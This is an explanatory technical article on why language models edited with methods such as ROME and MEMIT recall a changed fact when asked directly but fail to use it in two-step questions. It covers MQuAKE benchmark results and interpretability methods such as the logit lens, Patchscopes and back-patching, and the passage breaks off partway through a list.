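# Activation blockage in edited language models: why a stored fact is not retrieved in later reasoning steps

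## How facts are edited into a model and tested in two-step questions

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the preceding text. Training on a very large amount of text leaves many facts in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For example, a model given "The capital of Spain is" continues with "Madrid". Some of these facts were wrong when the model learned them, and others go out of date. Retraining a model to fix a handful of facts costs too much, so researchers have developed *knowledge editing* methods, which change chosen facts by directly altering a small part of the weights.

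An edited model can give the new fact when asked for it directly but still use the old one in a two-step question. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model edited to change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

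*Activation blockage* is a descriptive label, not an established term, for when a model correctly answers a direct question about an edited fact but does not retrieve the fact when a later reasoning step needs it. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "propagation failure" and "weak signal", and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "hopping too late", all of which include a guess about the cause.

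### Layers, positions and the residual stream

The models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector at each token position then passes upward through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters on which much of this research runs, has 28 of them; Llama 3 8B has 32. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

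$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream (its value at a given layer is also known as the hidden state), $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its MLP part.

Attention moves information between token positions, but only from earlier to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small two-layer network) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by its output vocabulary matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

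Layers run in order, so within one pass a layer can use only what lower layers have written. If the information "this is about Spain" first reaches the last position at layer 20, the MLPs of layers 1 to 19 have already run at that position without it.

Most editing methods treat the MLP as a store that maps keys to values. Its first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into an intermediate vector, the *key* $k$. Its output matrix $W$ turns the key into the *value* $v = Wk$, the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. For example, a key that stands for "Spain" produces a value that carries properties of Spain. $W$ holds all the entries on top of each other rather than in separate slots, as the best overall fit to $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are their values. Changing one entry therefore always risks disturbing others.

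### Triples, edits and hops

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Spain, capital, Madrid). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, as in (Spain, capital, Madrid → Hartford). In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish edits that modify a fact the model already has from edits that inject a new one. Only modifications, such as the Spain edit, leave behind an old answer that can resurface.

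A *hop* is one fact in a chain. If Barcelona replaces Picasso, the two-hop question becomes "the capital of the country where Barcelona is". Answering it requires the fact (Barcelona, country, Spain) and then the edited fact about Spain. Spain is the *bridge entity*, which links the two hops but is not named in the question. Because the edited fact comes second, this is a *second-hop edit*. The same edit is a *first-hop edit* in "the mayor of the capital of Spain", which requires the edited fact first and then an unedited one, the mayor of Hartford.

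| Role of the edit | Question | Correct answer after the edit | Answer if the old fact persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The capital of Spain | Hartford | Madrid |
| First hop | The mayor of the capital of Spain | Hartford's mayor | Madrid's mayor |
| Second hop | The capital of the country where Barcelona is | Hartford | Madrid |

Cohen and colleagues test both arrangements as Compositionality I (the edited fact first) and Compositionality II (the edited fact second). With a first-hop edit, the word "Spain" appears in the question, as it did in the prompt that produced the edit, whereas with a second-hop edit the model has to infer Spain internally before it can use the edited fact. Zhang and colleagues call a recall step explicit if the question states its subject and implicit if the model has to infer it.

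All this concerns *latent reasoning*, in which the model answers at once, without writing "Barcelona is in Spain" on the way.

### ROME, step by step

Most later work extends or criticises ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used an experiment they call causal tracing to find where in the network a fact is stored. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run they recorded all hidden states. In the corrupted run they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the last run they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the clean run, to measure how much of the lost probability that state recovered.

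Restoring a state in the middle of the network, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded from this that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Every prompt in the experiment names its subject, so the evidence does not cover questions in which the subject is an unnamed bridge entity.

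The edit changes the output matrix $W$ of one MLP layer. In GPT-J the default is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). The Spain edit works as follows.

To compute the key $k^*$, ROME runs the model on many short texts, each a random sequence of 2 to 10 tokens followed by "Spain". It records the key vector at the last token of the name in the chosen layer, then averages these vectors because the text before the name slightly changes them.

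ROME next looks for the value, a vector $v^*$ which, as the MLP's output at that same position, makes the model complete "The capital of Spain is" with "Hartford". It finds the vector by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each lower an error score, while the model's weights stay fixed. The score combines the improbability of "Hartford" after the prompt, again with random text in front, with a penalty for any shift in how the model continues "Spain is a". The penalty is meant to keep the model treating Spain as a country. The score does not measure whether the vector is useful in a question that takes a further step, or in one that reaches Spain by way of Barcelona.

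**The weights.** Now the matrix has to return $v^*$ for $k^*$ and change as little as possible otherwise. As a problem in least squares, ROME seeks the matrix $\hat W$ that minimises $\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert$ subject to $\hat W k^* = v^*$. If the original $W$ is already the best fit to the stored pairs, then $W KK^\top = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^{*\top}$. Subtract one equation from the other, write $C$ for $KK^\top$, and what remains is $\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k^*)^\top$. The constraint fixes $\Lambda$, and the whole update reads

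$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ reduces the fraction to $v^* - Wk^*$, the gap between ROME's target value and the value the old matrix returned. Adding this gap to $Wk^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. The correction is called "rank one" because it is a single column times a single row. $C$ is the (uncentred) covariance of keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from directions in which ordinary keys have large components. How strongly the correction affects the output for any other key depends on that key's overlap with $C^{-1}k^*$.

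In a direct-recall test of the method on 10,000 question-answering records, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited statements.

### MEMIT, PMET and WISE

ROME writes one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which is designed for thousands of edits at a time. MEMIT computes a target hidden state at the top of a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), then edits each MLP in the range to supply a roughly equal share of the change needed to reach it. It updates the layers from the bottom up and remeasures the remaining gap after each update, because a change in layer 3 alters the input to layer 4.

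PMET (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) searches for the attention output and the MLP output together but uses only the MLP part to change weights. It also spreads the change less thinly across layers than MEMIT does. With a range of six layers, the lowest takes $1/\sqrt{6}$ of the gap, about 41%, compared with one sixth in MEMIT. ROME, MEMIT and PMET all belong to the *locate-then-edit* family, which chooses layers thought to hold a fact and computes a weight change there. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, PMET still recalled 99.5% of the new facts, but Li and colleagues write that models edited with PMET or MEMIT "cannot reason using the edited knowledge".

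*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original weights unchanged, copies the output matrix of one MLP in a mid-to-late layer (layer 27, for instance), and trains the edits into the copy. For each input, a gate measures how far the copy's output is from the original's and switches to the copy if that distance exceeds the smallest one seen among the edits. The new fact about Spain therefore enters the residual stream near the top of the network, and only if the query is similar enough to an edited one to open the gate.

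### MQuAKE and its three scores

The standard test for edits in multi-step questions is MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023). They sampled chains of two, three or four facts from Wikidata, a public database of subject-relation-object triples. In each chain, the object of one fact is the subject of the next. They used only 37 common relations and well-known entities, and removed every chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall individually. This filter rules out the possibility that the model failed a multi-step question because it lacked one of the facts.

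The researchers had ChatGPT write three phrasings of the question for each chain. They then replaced the object of one or more facts with another object of the same kind. For example, one question asks for the city where the employer of the creator of the film *WALL-E* has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

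This counterfactual part, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 instances, of which 4,879 have two hops. A smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 instances based on real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as a new head of government. Most papers use a subset of 3,000 counterfactual instances, with 1,000 for each chain length. Zhong and colleagues corrected that subset in September 2024 because some instances conflicted with others, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable.

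The benchmark reports three measures. Edit-wise success is the share of edited facts that the model recalls when prompted for them directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of chains for which it recalls every fact, edited or not. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of instances in which it answers the whole question correctly. One of the editing methods, MEND, trains a helper network to produce the weight changes. These are the results for GPT-J on the counterfactual subset, in per cent, with the edits for one instance applied at a time.

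| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Whole question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 |

The fall in GPT-J's accuracy on whole questions, from 40.5% before editing to 7.4% after, is a fairer measure of the damage than the gap between 88.3% and 7.4%, because the unedited model already failed on about 60% of questions whose every component it knew. Even this fall may slightly overstate the damage from ROME, since an unedited model can sometimes answer a question about the real world from associations in its training text, without chaining facts. That shortcut is not available when an edit has just moved a university to Beijing. Still, the fall is steep, and it is steeper on the real-world changes,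 where ROME reached 100% on the edited facts and 97.7% on complete sets of single facts, while accuracy on whole questions went from 34.3% to 0.3%.

Scoring rules differ between papers. Zhong and colleagues use a lenient rule that counts an instance as correct if the model answers any one of the three phrasings correctly. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) also reports accuracy per question, counting each phrasing separately. *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter rule, hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. This rule rejects right answers reached through wrong steps, but it cannot be applied to latent reasoning because the model must write down its intermediate answers.

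A single MQuAKE score also combines results for edits at different places in the chain. He and colleagues measured these separately for two-hop questions, using GPT-J with a ROME edit in layer 5 and a prompt that encouraged an immediate answer. In the 240 instances with a first-hop edit, the model correctly answered 92.5% of direct questions about the edited fact, 90.8% about the other fact, and 28.3% of the two-hop questions. In the 359 instances with a second-hop edit, as in the Barcelona question, the figures were 79.7%, 74.9% and 3.9%. If the two hops succeeded or failed independently, the model would have answered about 84% and 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, far more than it did in either case.

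### Tools for looking inside

Low accuracy shows that the model's final answers do not reflect the edited fact. To find where the fact was lost, researchers examine or alter the hidden states between the question and the answer.

The *logit lens* takes a hidden state $h$ from an intermediate layer and passes it through the output vocabulary matrix $W_U$, as though the network ended there. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$. Applying the lens at each layer to the last position of the Barcelona question gives a curve each for "Spain", "Madrid" and "Hartford". Zhang and colleagues rescale each curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. Their plots therefore show the layer at which each word is most probable, but a peak of 1 can stand for a very small probability.

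*Patchscopes* uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. The researcher takes a hidden state from the run being studied, inserts it into a different prompt at the position of a dummy word, and has the model continue the text. If the prompt calls for a description of the dummy word and the model describes a country on the Iberian peninsula, the hidden state encoded Spain. Yao and colleagues use this method to record the first layer at which the bridge entity appears at a given position.

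A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on hidden states from many prompts. It computes weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state and outputs a label, such as the country the prompt is about. Unlike the logit lens, it learns its own weights, so it can detect information stored in a form the vocabulary matrix does not translate, including information the model never uses.

In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run and checks whether the output changes. The causal tracing behind ROME is a version of this method. Yao and colleagues asked about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and replaced the representation of France at the last position with one of China. If the model depends on that representation for the second hop, its answer should switch to the renminbi. In an edited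 model, one could take a hidden state from the direct question about Spain, where the edit works, and insert it into the Barcelona question, where it fails.

*Back-patching* uses a single prompt. The researcher copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, then resumes the run from there. Suppose "Spain" appears at the last position only at layer 20, above the layers that hold the fact about its capital. Copying that state into layer 8 sends it through layers 9 to 20 a second time, with Spain already present. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the weights already contained the needed fact, but the model had represented the bridge entity too late or too weakly to retrieve it.

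## What "stored but not retrieved" means and how it can be shown

The statement that an edited model has stored a fact but does not retrieve it combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The table lists four of them separately for the Spain edit.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights have changed | An MLP's output matrix differs from the original | Whether a given question activates the change |
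| The new fact is decodable | The logit lens, Patchscopes or a probe finds "Hartford" in a hidden state | Whether later layers use it |
| The hidden state affects the answer | Replacing that state changes what the model answers | Whether "Hartford" beats the other candidates |
| The model outputs the new fact | The model writes "Hartford" | How it got there |

The weights are the same for every prompt, but everything else in the table holds for one prompt at a time. For example, "Hartford" may be decodable at layer 20 when the question names Spain, but nowhere when it names Barcelona. Activation blockage is a difference between two prompts run on the same edited weights. The model outputs the new fact when asked directly, but on the multi-hop question the new fact either never appears in the residual stream where the later step needs it, or appears there without affecting the answer. Only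 a failure to retrieve or use the edited fact counts as blockage. If a model asked for the mayor of the capital of Spain gets as far as Hartford but cannot recall Hartford's mayor, the failure doesn't count, because the model retrieved the edited fact and failed on the next one.

The papers classify these failures differently. Yao and colleagues use "reasoning gaps" for cases where a model has both facts but fails to chain them. They use "propagation failure" when the bridge entity does not reach the last position, and "weak signal" when it arrives too weakly to trigger the second hop. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses "superficial editing" for a related failure, in which the edited model returns to its original knowledge when given carefully crafted prompts, whether or not they require a chain of facts.

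### Failures and successes that look alike

Some edits fail but still appear successful under *teacher forcing*, in which the model receives the earlier tokens of the correct answer while predicting the next one. For example, a tester gives the model "The capital of Spain is Hart" and checks whether it adds "ford". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) puts the success rate of current methods at 38.5%, compared with a reported 96.8%, and identifies teacher forcing as the most serious cause of the gap because it leaks both the content and the length of the answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without teacher forcing on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method that restricts weight changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without. UltraEdit, which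 needs no training of its own, fell from 89.9% to 58.5%.

If an edit fails when the model writes freely, there is no stored fact whose retrieval could be blocked. This matters when interpreting WISE's low score on MQuAKE-CF. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model edited with WISE answered only 24.0% of whole questions, but it also answered only 38.2% of single-hop questions.

Other edits fail when the prompt is reworded. An edited model may answer "Hartford" after "The capital of Spain is" but "Madrid" after "Spain's seat of government is in". When Gu and colleagues rephrased the edited questions, AlphaEdit's score in free writing dropped from 78.0% to 67.8%. A two-hop question also rewords the original, so some of its failures may come from the rewording rather than the extra hop. A fair comparison for the Barcelona question would be "the capital of the country called Spain",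 which keeps most of the wording and names the bridge entity.

Even before editing, the model could not chain the hops in some questions. On MQuAKE-CF, Yao and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 79.0% on single hops and 27.0% on whole multi-hop questions. Imperfect recall explains only part of this gap, because if the hops succeeded independently at the single-hop rate, the model would answer about half of an equal mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions. The gap remains in the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 75.6% and 34.7%.

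After ROME edits, the 8B model scored 86.8% on single hops and 17.6% on whole questions; after MEMIT edits, it scored 76.3% and 11.5%. As with GPT-J, only the drop from the unedited score can be attributed to editing, but that drop is a net figure, in which newly correct answers offset some of the new failures. A cleaner measure would count failures only among the questions that the unedited model answered correctly.

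The last thing that can be mistaken for blockage is a broken shortcut. For example, a model may name Paris as the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country only because the tower and the city so often occur together. If an edit breaks that association, the failure looks like blockage. Yao and colleagues tested for shortcuts by deleting the first relation from the question and keeping the cases that the model still answered correctly. They then used AlphaEdit to change the first fact. If the model relied only on a direct association, like the one between the tower and Paris, this change should not affect its answer, but in about 65% of cases the edited model gave the updated answer. Most of these apparent shortcuts therefore seem to have involved real chaining, while the rest could be shortcuts or failed edits.

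Editing can also create a shortcut. If an edit makes the model write "Hartford" whenever Spain is active, the model will answer the Barcelona question correctly without using the relation "capital".

### Whether the edit stores a fact at all

Activation blockage presupposes that the edit put a fact into the weights. Three lines of research cast doubt on this.

The oldest concerns location. ROME's designers chose its layer because causal tracing pointed there, which suggests that an edit overwrites the old fact where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests that idea fact by fact. If it is right, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. The researchers took 652 facts from CounterFact, a data set that pairs each fact with a false new answer, and used only facts that GPT-J already answered correctly. They traced which MLP layers carried each fact,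 restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. Separately, they edited each fact with ROME in each of nine layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability the edit achieved.

Stronger tracing effects did not predict greater edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. ROME's edit success averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% everywhere except the last layer, so there was little variation between facts to explain. That does not fully account for the weak relationship, because tracing also added little in tests with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with edits that erased or strengthened a fact. In those conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance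 on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, for example. Edits in layers 4 to 9 still succeed on those facts. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others, which would leave the old fact in place. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) offers similar evidence. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that carries out a given task. For two such circuits, editing parts outside the circuit made the new answer more probable than editing the circuit itself, although editing the full model worked best.

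A harsher criticism is that the edit stores something less than a fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four data sets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then had the model continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" is now wrong, and judge whether it is true that her mother tongue is English. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

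| Data set | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | New statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |

Liu and colleagues also edited the negated sentence ("is not English") into the model and then asked the ordinary question. On CounterFact, the MEMIT-edited model still answered with the target 81.5% of the time. They conclude that editing builds a shortcut from the subject to the new answer, much as an adversarial attack flips an image classifier's label with a small, meaningless change.

 

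A ROME-style edit could produce this result even without a shortcut in that strong sense. The edit acts at the last token of "Darrieux", and attention cannot carry information from the later words "is not" back to that position. The edited layer therefore adds the same vector to the residual stream with or without the negation, and later layers have to account for the negation.

Liu and colleagues give no figures for how an unedited model completes negated sentences. It might well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", in which case the fault lies in how the model handles negation. The failure is also not universal. On Wiki-Counterfact, the new answer followed "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases across the nine methods on Llama. The true-or-false scores are somewhat harsh, because the researchers dropped statements that the model labelled true both before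 and after the edit but kept those whose label changed from true to false.

Gu and colleagues tested for what they call *surface compliance*, in which the model writes the new answer when it can respond freely but does not choose it when the old answer is also an option. They edited 1,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering data set, into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then had the model choose between its original answer and the new one, and in some runs they added "uncertain" as a third option. RLEdit, the third editor in the comparison, uses reinforcement learning to produce its weight changes.

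| Model | Writes the new answer (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

If both columns cover the same items, the RLEdit model wrote the new answer without choosing it for at least 30% of them. AlphaEdit largely passes, which is evidence against the claim that editing itself produces only surface compliance. Its success is fragile, though. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one in 5.9% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model, but their table puts both slightly above it. They also do not make clear which items the percentages cover.

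The term "stored" can be defended well against much of this. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* itself points out that tracing shows where a running model carries a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. Many layers could hold a fact even if only some of them do, so a mismatch between tracing and editing does not show that the edit stored nothing.

The defender can also argue that failing the behavioural tests does not show that the fact is missing. To choose option B, or to judge a statement true, a model has to retrieve the fact and then use it. A model may fail because the task does not bring out a fact that its weights hold, which is close to what activation blockage means.

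If every failure counts as a failure of retrieval, no result could show that a fact was missing. Anyone who claims that the fact is stored but not retrieved therefore has to show that the model, with the same edited weights, can produce the new fact in the multi-hop question after a change that does not itself supply the fact.

Anthropic avoids the yes-or-no question by measuring "belief depth", the degree to which an edited fact behaves like knowledge from the original training. The measure covers generality (whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as estimates several logical steps removed from it), robustness under argument, and internal representations. On this view, a blocked fact is a shallow belief. This is a reasonable way to grade editing methods, but it does not identify the step at which retrieval fails.

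### What would count as proof

A probe can find "Spain" in a hidden state that plays no part in the answer. In the unedited Llama model, Yao and colleagues' Patchscopes tests detected the bridge entity at the last position in 67.8% of the two-hop questions that the model answered correctly. They also detected it in 59.8% of a set of questions that the model got wrong, even though the model could use the same second fact in other questions. A negative result is also weak evidence, because the state may hold the information in a form that the tool can't detect. At a minimum, researchers should compare a probe's result with its result on the unedited model for the same question, and test the probe on entities outside its training data.

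Patching can also test whether a representation affects the answer. When Yao and colleagues replaced the bridge entity at the last position with another, the Llama model's answer changed to match in 85% of cases, so the model was using that representation. In an edited model, the interpretation depends on where the inserted state comes from. A state taken from above the edited layer in the direct question may already contain "Hartford", in which case inserting it supplies the answer. A state from below the edited layer can represent "Spain" without containing the edited fact. If inserting this state makes the model answer the Barcelona question with "Hartford", the edited weights must have supplied the new fact.

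Several controls make such a result harder to explain away:

- The same patch in the unedited model should give "Madrid". If it gives "Hartford", the inserted state contained the answer.
- A state for France should give "Paris". Otherwise the patch may work by disturbing the old answer rather than by supplying the right country.
- An edit of similar size to an unrelated fact should leave the Barcelona question alone. This checks for general damage, which is a live possibility with ROME: in Yao and colleagues' tests, Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 67.9% to 61.4% after ROME edits. MEMIT left it at 67.9%, so broad damage is a poor explanation for MEMIT's low multi-hop scores.

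Evidence from an unedited model can show which routes are available for answering a two-step question, but it cannot establish why an edited model fails. An unedited model that misses such a question has usually failed to connect two facts, whereas an edited model that answers "Madrid" to the Barcelona question may have connected them using the old fact about Spain. If so, the bridge entity reached the second step, and propagation failure is the wrong diagnosis. The edited fact was also added to the model differently, since ROME writes it into a single matrix, while training may have spread the old fact over many layers.

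Yao and colleagues' figures on where the bridge entity appears come from unedited models. They looked inside edited models only in individual examples. In one, they changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom and asked for the capital of his country. The MEMIT-edited model answered "Moscow" and the AlphaEdit-edited model answered "Birmingham". The answer would have been "Washington" if the models had still used the old fact, and "London" if the edit had worked.

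## How an unedited model answers a two-step question, and where it fails

Language models often fail to combine two facts they can recall separately, even when neither fact has been edited. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 two-hop chains. Together the models answered 119 of 120 single-hop questions correctly, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

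Much larger models still often fail at multi-hop questions. Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested newer DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off, only on chains whose facts the model could each recall separately. These models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

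When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, under invented names and among sixteen decoy chains, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly. They can combine two facts they have just read. They have difficulty when they must recall the facts from their weights, possibly because attention can reach a fact in the prompt in every layer, while a fact in the weights may be accessible only in certain layers.

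### The path from question to answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a path through the network that would explain this. Their main example is "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. On their account:

1. In the early layers, the model works out at the last token of the first-hop phrase ("Imagine") that the performer is John Lennon.
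2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last position of the prompt ("is").
3. In the later layers, the model recalls Lennon's spouse at that last position and outputs "Yoko Ono".

Yao and colleagues add that the second relation, "spouse", also has to reach the last position. They write the whole computation as one function inside another,

$$e_3 = F_2(F_1(e_1, r_1), r_2),$$

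where $e_1$ is *Imagine*, $r_1$ is "performer" and $r_2$ is "spouse". The inner function $F_1$ returns the bridge entity $e_2$, and $F_2$ turns it into the answer $e_3$. Each function takes up some layers, so $F_2$ has only the layers that remain once $F_1$ has finished.

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata to test the path. To exclude answers that a model could reach without the bridge entity, they ran each query twice more, each time with part of it removed. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of *Imagine* is", they dropped the query for that model. From the remaining queries they drew two samples for each of six models in the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. One sample contained two-hop questions that the model answered correctly, and the other contained those it got wrong even though it answered the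 two hops correctly as separate questions. The samples ranged from 172 to 656 questions.

They then used Patchscopes to search the hidden states for the entity. They inserted the state from each layer into every layer of the second prompt and had the model write three continuations for each insertion. If any continuation named the entity, they counted it as present. This rule is generous, since each state in a 32-layer model gets 96 chances.

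Depending on the model, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first-hop phrase in 46–75% of the correctly answered questions and 41–78% of the failed ones, so the first hop seems to work about as often in failures as in successes. The difference was much larger for the final answer, which appeared at the last position in 71–86% of the correctly answered questions but only 33–65% of the failed ones.

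The two steps mostly happen in the proposed order. When the 32-layer Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at the first-hop phrase at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last position at layer 13.5. When the model failed, the bridge entity appeared later, at layer 11.9. The paper takes its title from this delay, but the delay is not consistent across models. It was about two layers in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, about one in Pythia 12B, and almost zero in the other three models.

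To test whether information moves from the first-hop phrase to the last position, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between them, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last position and in what each layer added there. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 71–97% of questions. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer began at layer 10.2 on average in correctly answered questions and at layer 7.5 in failed ones, earlier than the bridge entity usually appeared. It looks as though attention copied the result of the first hop before the model had finished computing it. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because any change in the text counted as a detection for failed questions, while for correctly answered ones blocking had to remove the correct answer.

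In three of the six models, the final answer first appeared at the last position in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did, which does not fit this path well. In Llama 3 70B, the averages were layer 30.7 for the answer and layer 35.2 for the bridge entity. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so they do not show the order within any single question. Still, the model could be completing both hops at "Imagine" and sending only the answer onward. This is possible because the model has already read "spouse" by the time it reaches "Imagine".

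### Back-patching and what it repairs

If the second hop starts too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact it needs. The lower layers hold many facts, since the first hop uses them. Biran and colleagues therefore used back-patching to give the model a second pass through those layers.

Back-patching repaired 32–66% of the failed questions. In Llama 3 8B, it repaired 47.2% at the last position and 38.8% at the first-hop phrase. The last position also gave the higher rate in the other Llama models, which suggests that the second hop is the more common point of failure in Llama models. In both Pythia models, the first-hop phrase gave the higher rate, by about ten percentage points in Pythia 6.9B and just over one in Pythia 12B. In Llama 2 13B, the successful patches at the last position mostly moved a state from the upper layers into the lower ones. This would be expected if the upper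 layers had the bridge entity and the lower layers had the fact about it.

These rates are generous because a question counted as repaired if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With so many attempts, some patches could produce the right answer by chance, particularly when it is a common answer such as a large country. Biran and colleagues do not report how often the same number of patches with unrelated hidden states would succeed, so it is unclear how much of the 32–66% is due to the mechanism they propose. The 100% success rate on questions the model already answered correctly adds little evidence, since it required only one patch per question that left the answer unchanged.

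When a second pass corrects the answer, it may have given the model access to a fact that only the lower layers hold. Or it may have strengthened a representation of the bridge entity that was too weak the first time, in which case the later layers were already able to retrieve the fact.

### Weak signals and failed propagation

Yao and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They used the same queries, again without shortcuts, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers.

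They first checked whether the content of the last position controls the answer. Swapping the bridge entity there, as in the earlier question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, changed the answer as predicted in 85.35% of cases in Llama and 97.29% in Qwen. They also swapped the relation. Replacing "official currency" with "capital", for example, should change the answer from the euro to Paris. These swaps changed the answer as predicted in only 56.20% of cases in Llama and 55.40% in Qwen. This is strong evidence that the second hop reads the bridge entity from the last position, but weaker evidence that it reads the relation from there.

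They then sorted the questions into three groups. In all of them, the model answers both single-hop questions correctly.

- *Correct*: the model also answers the two-hop question.
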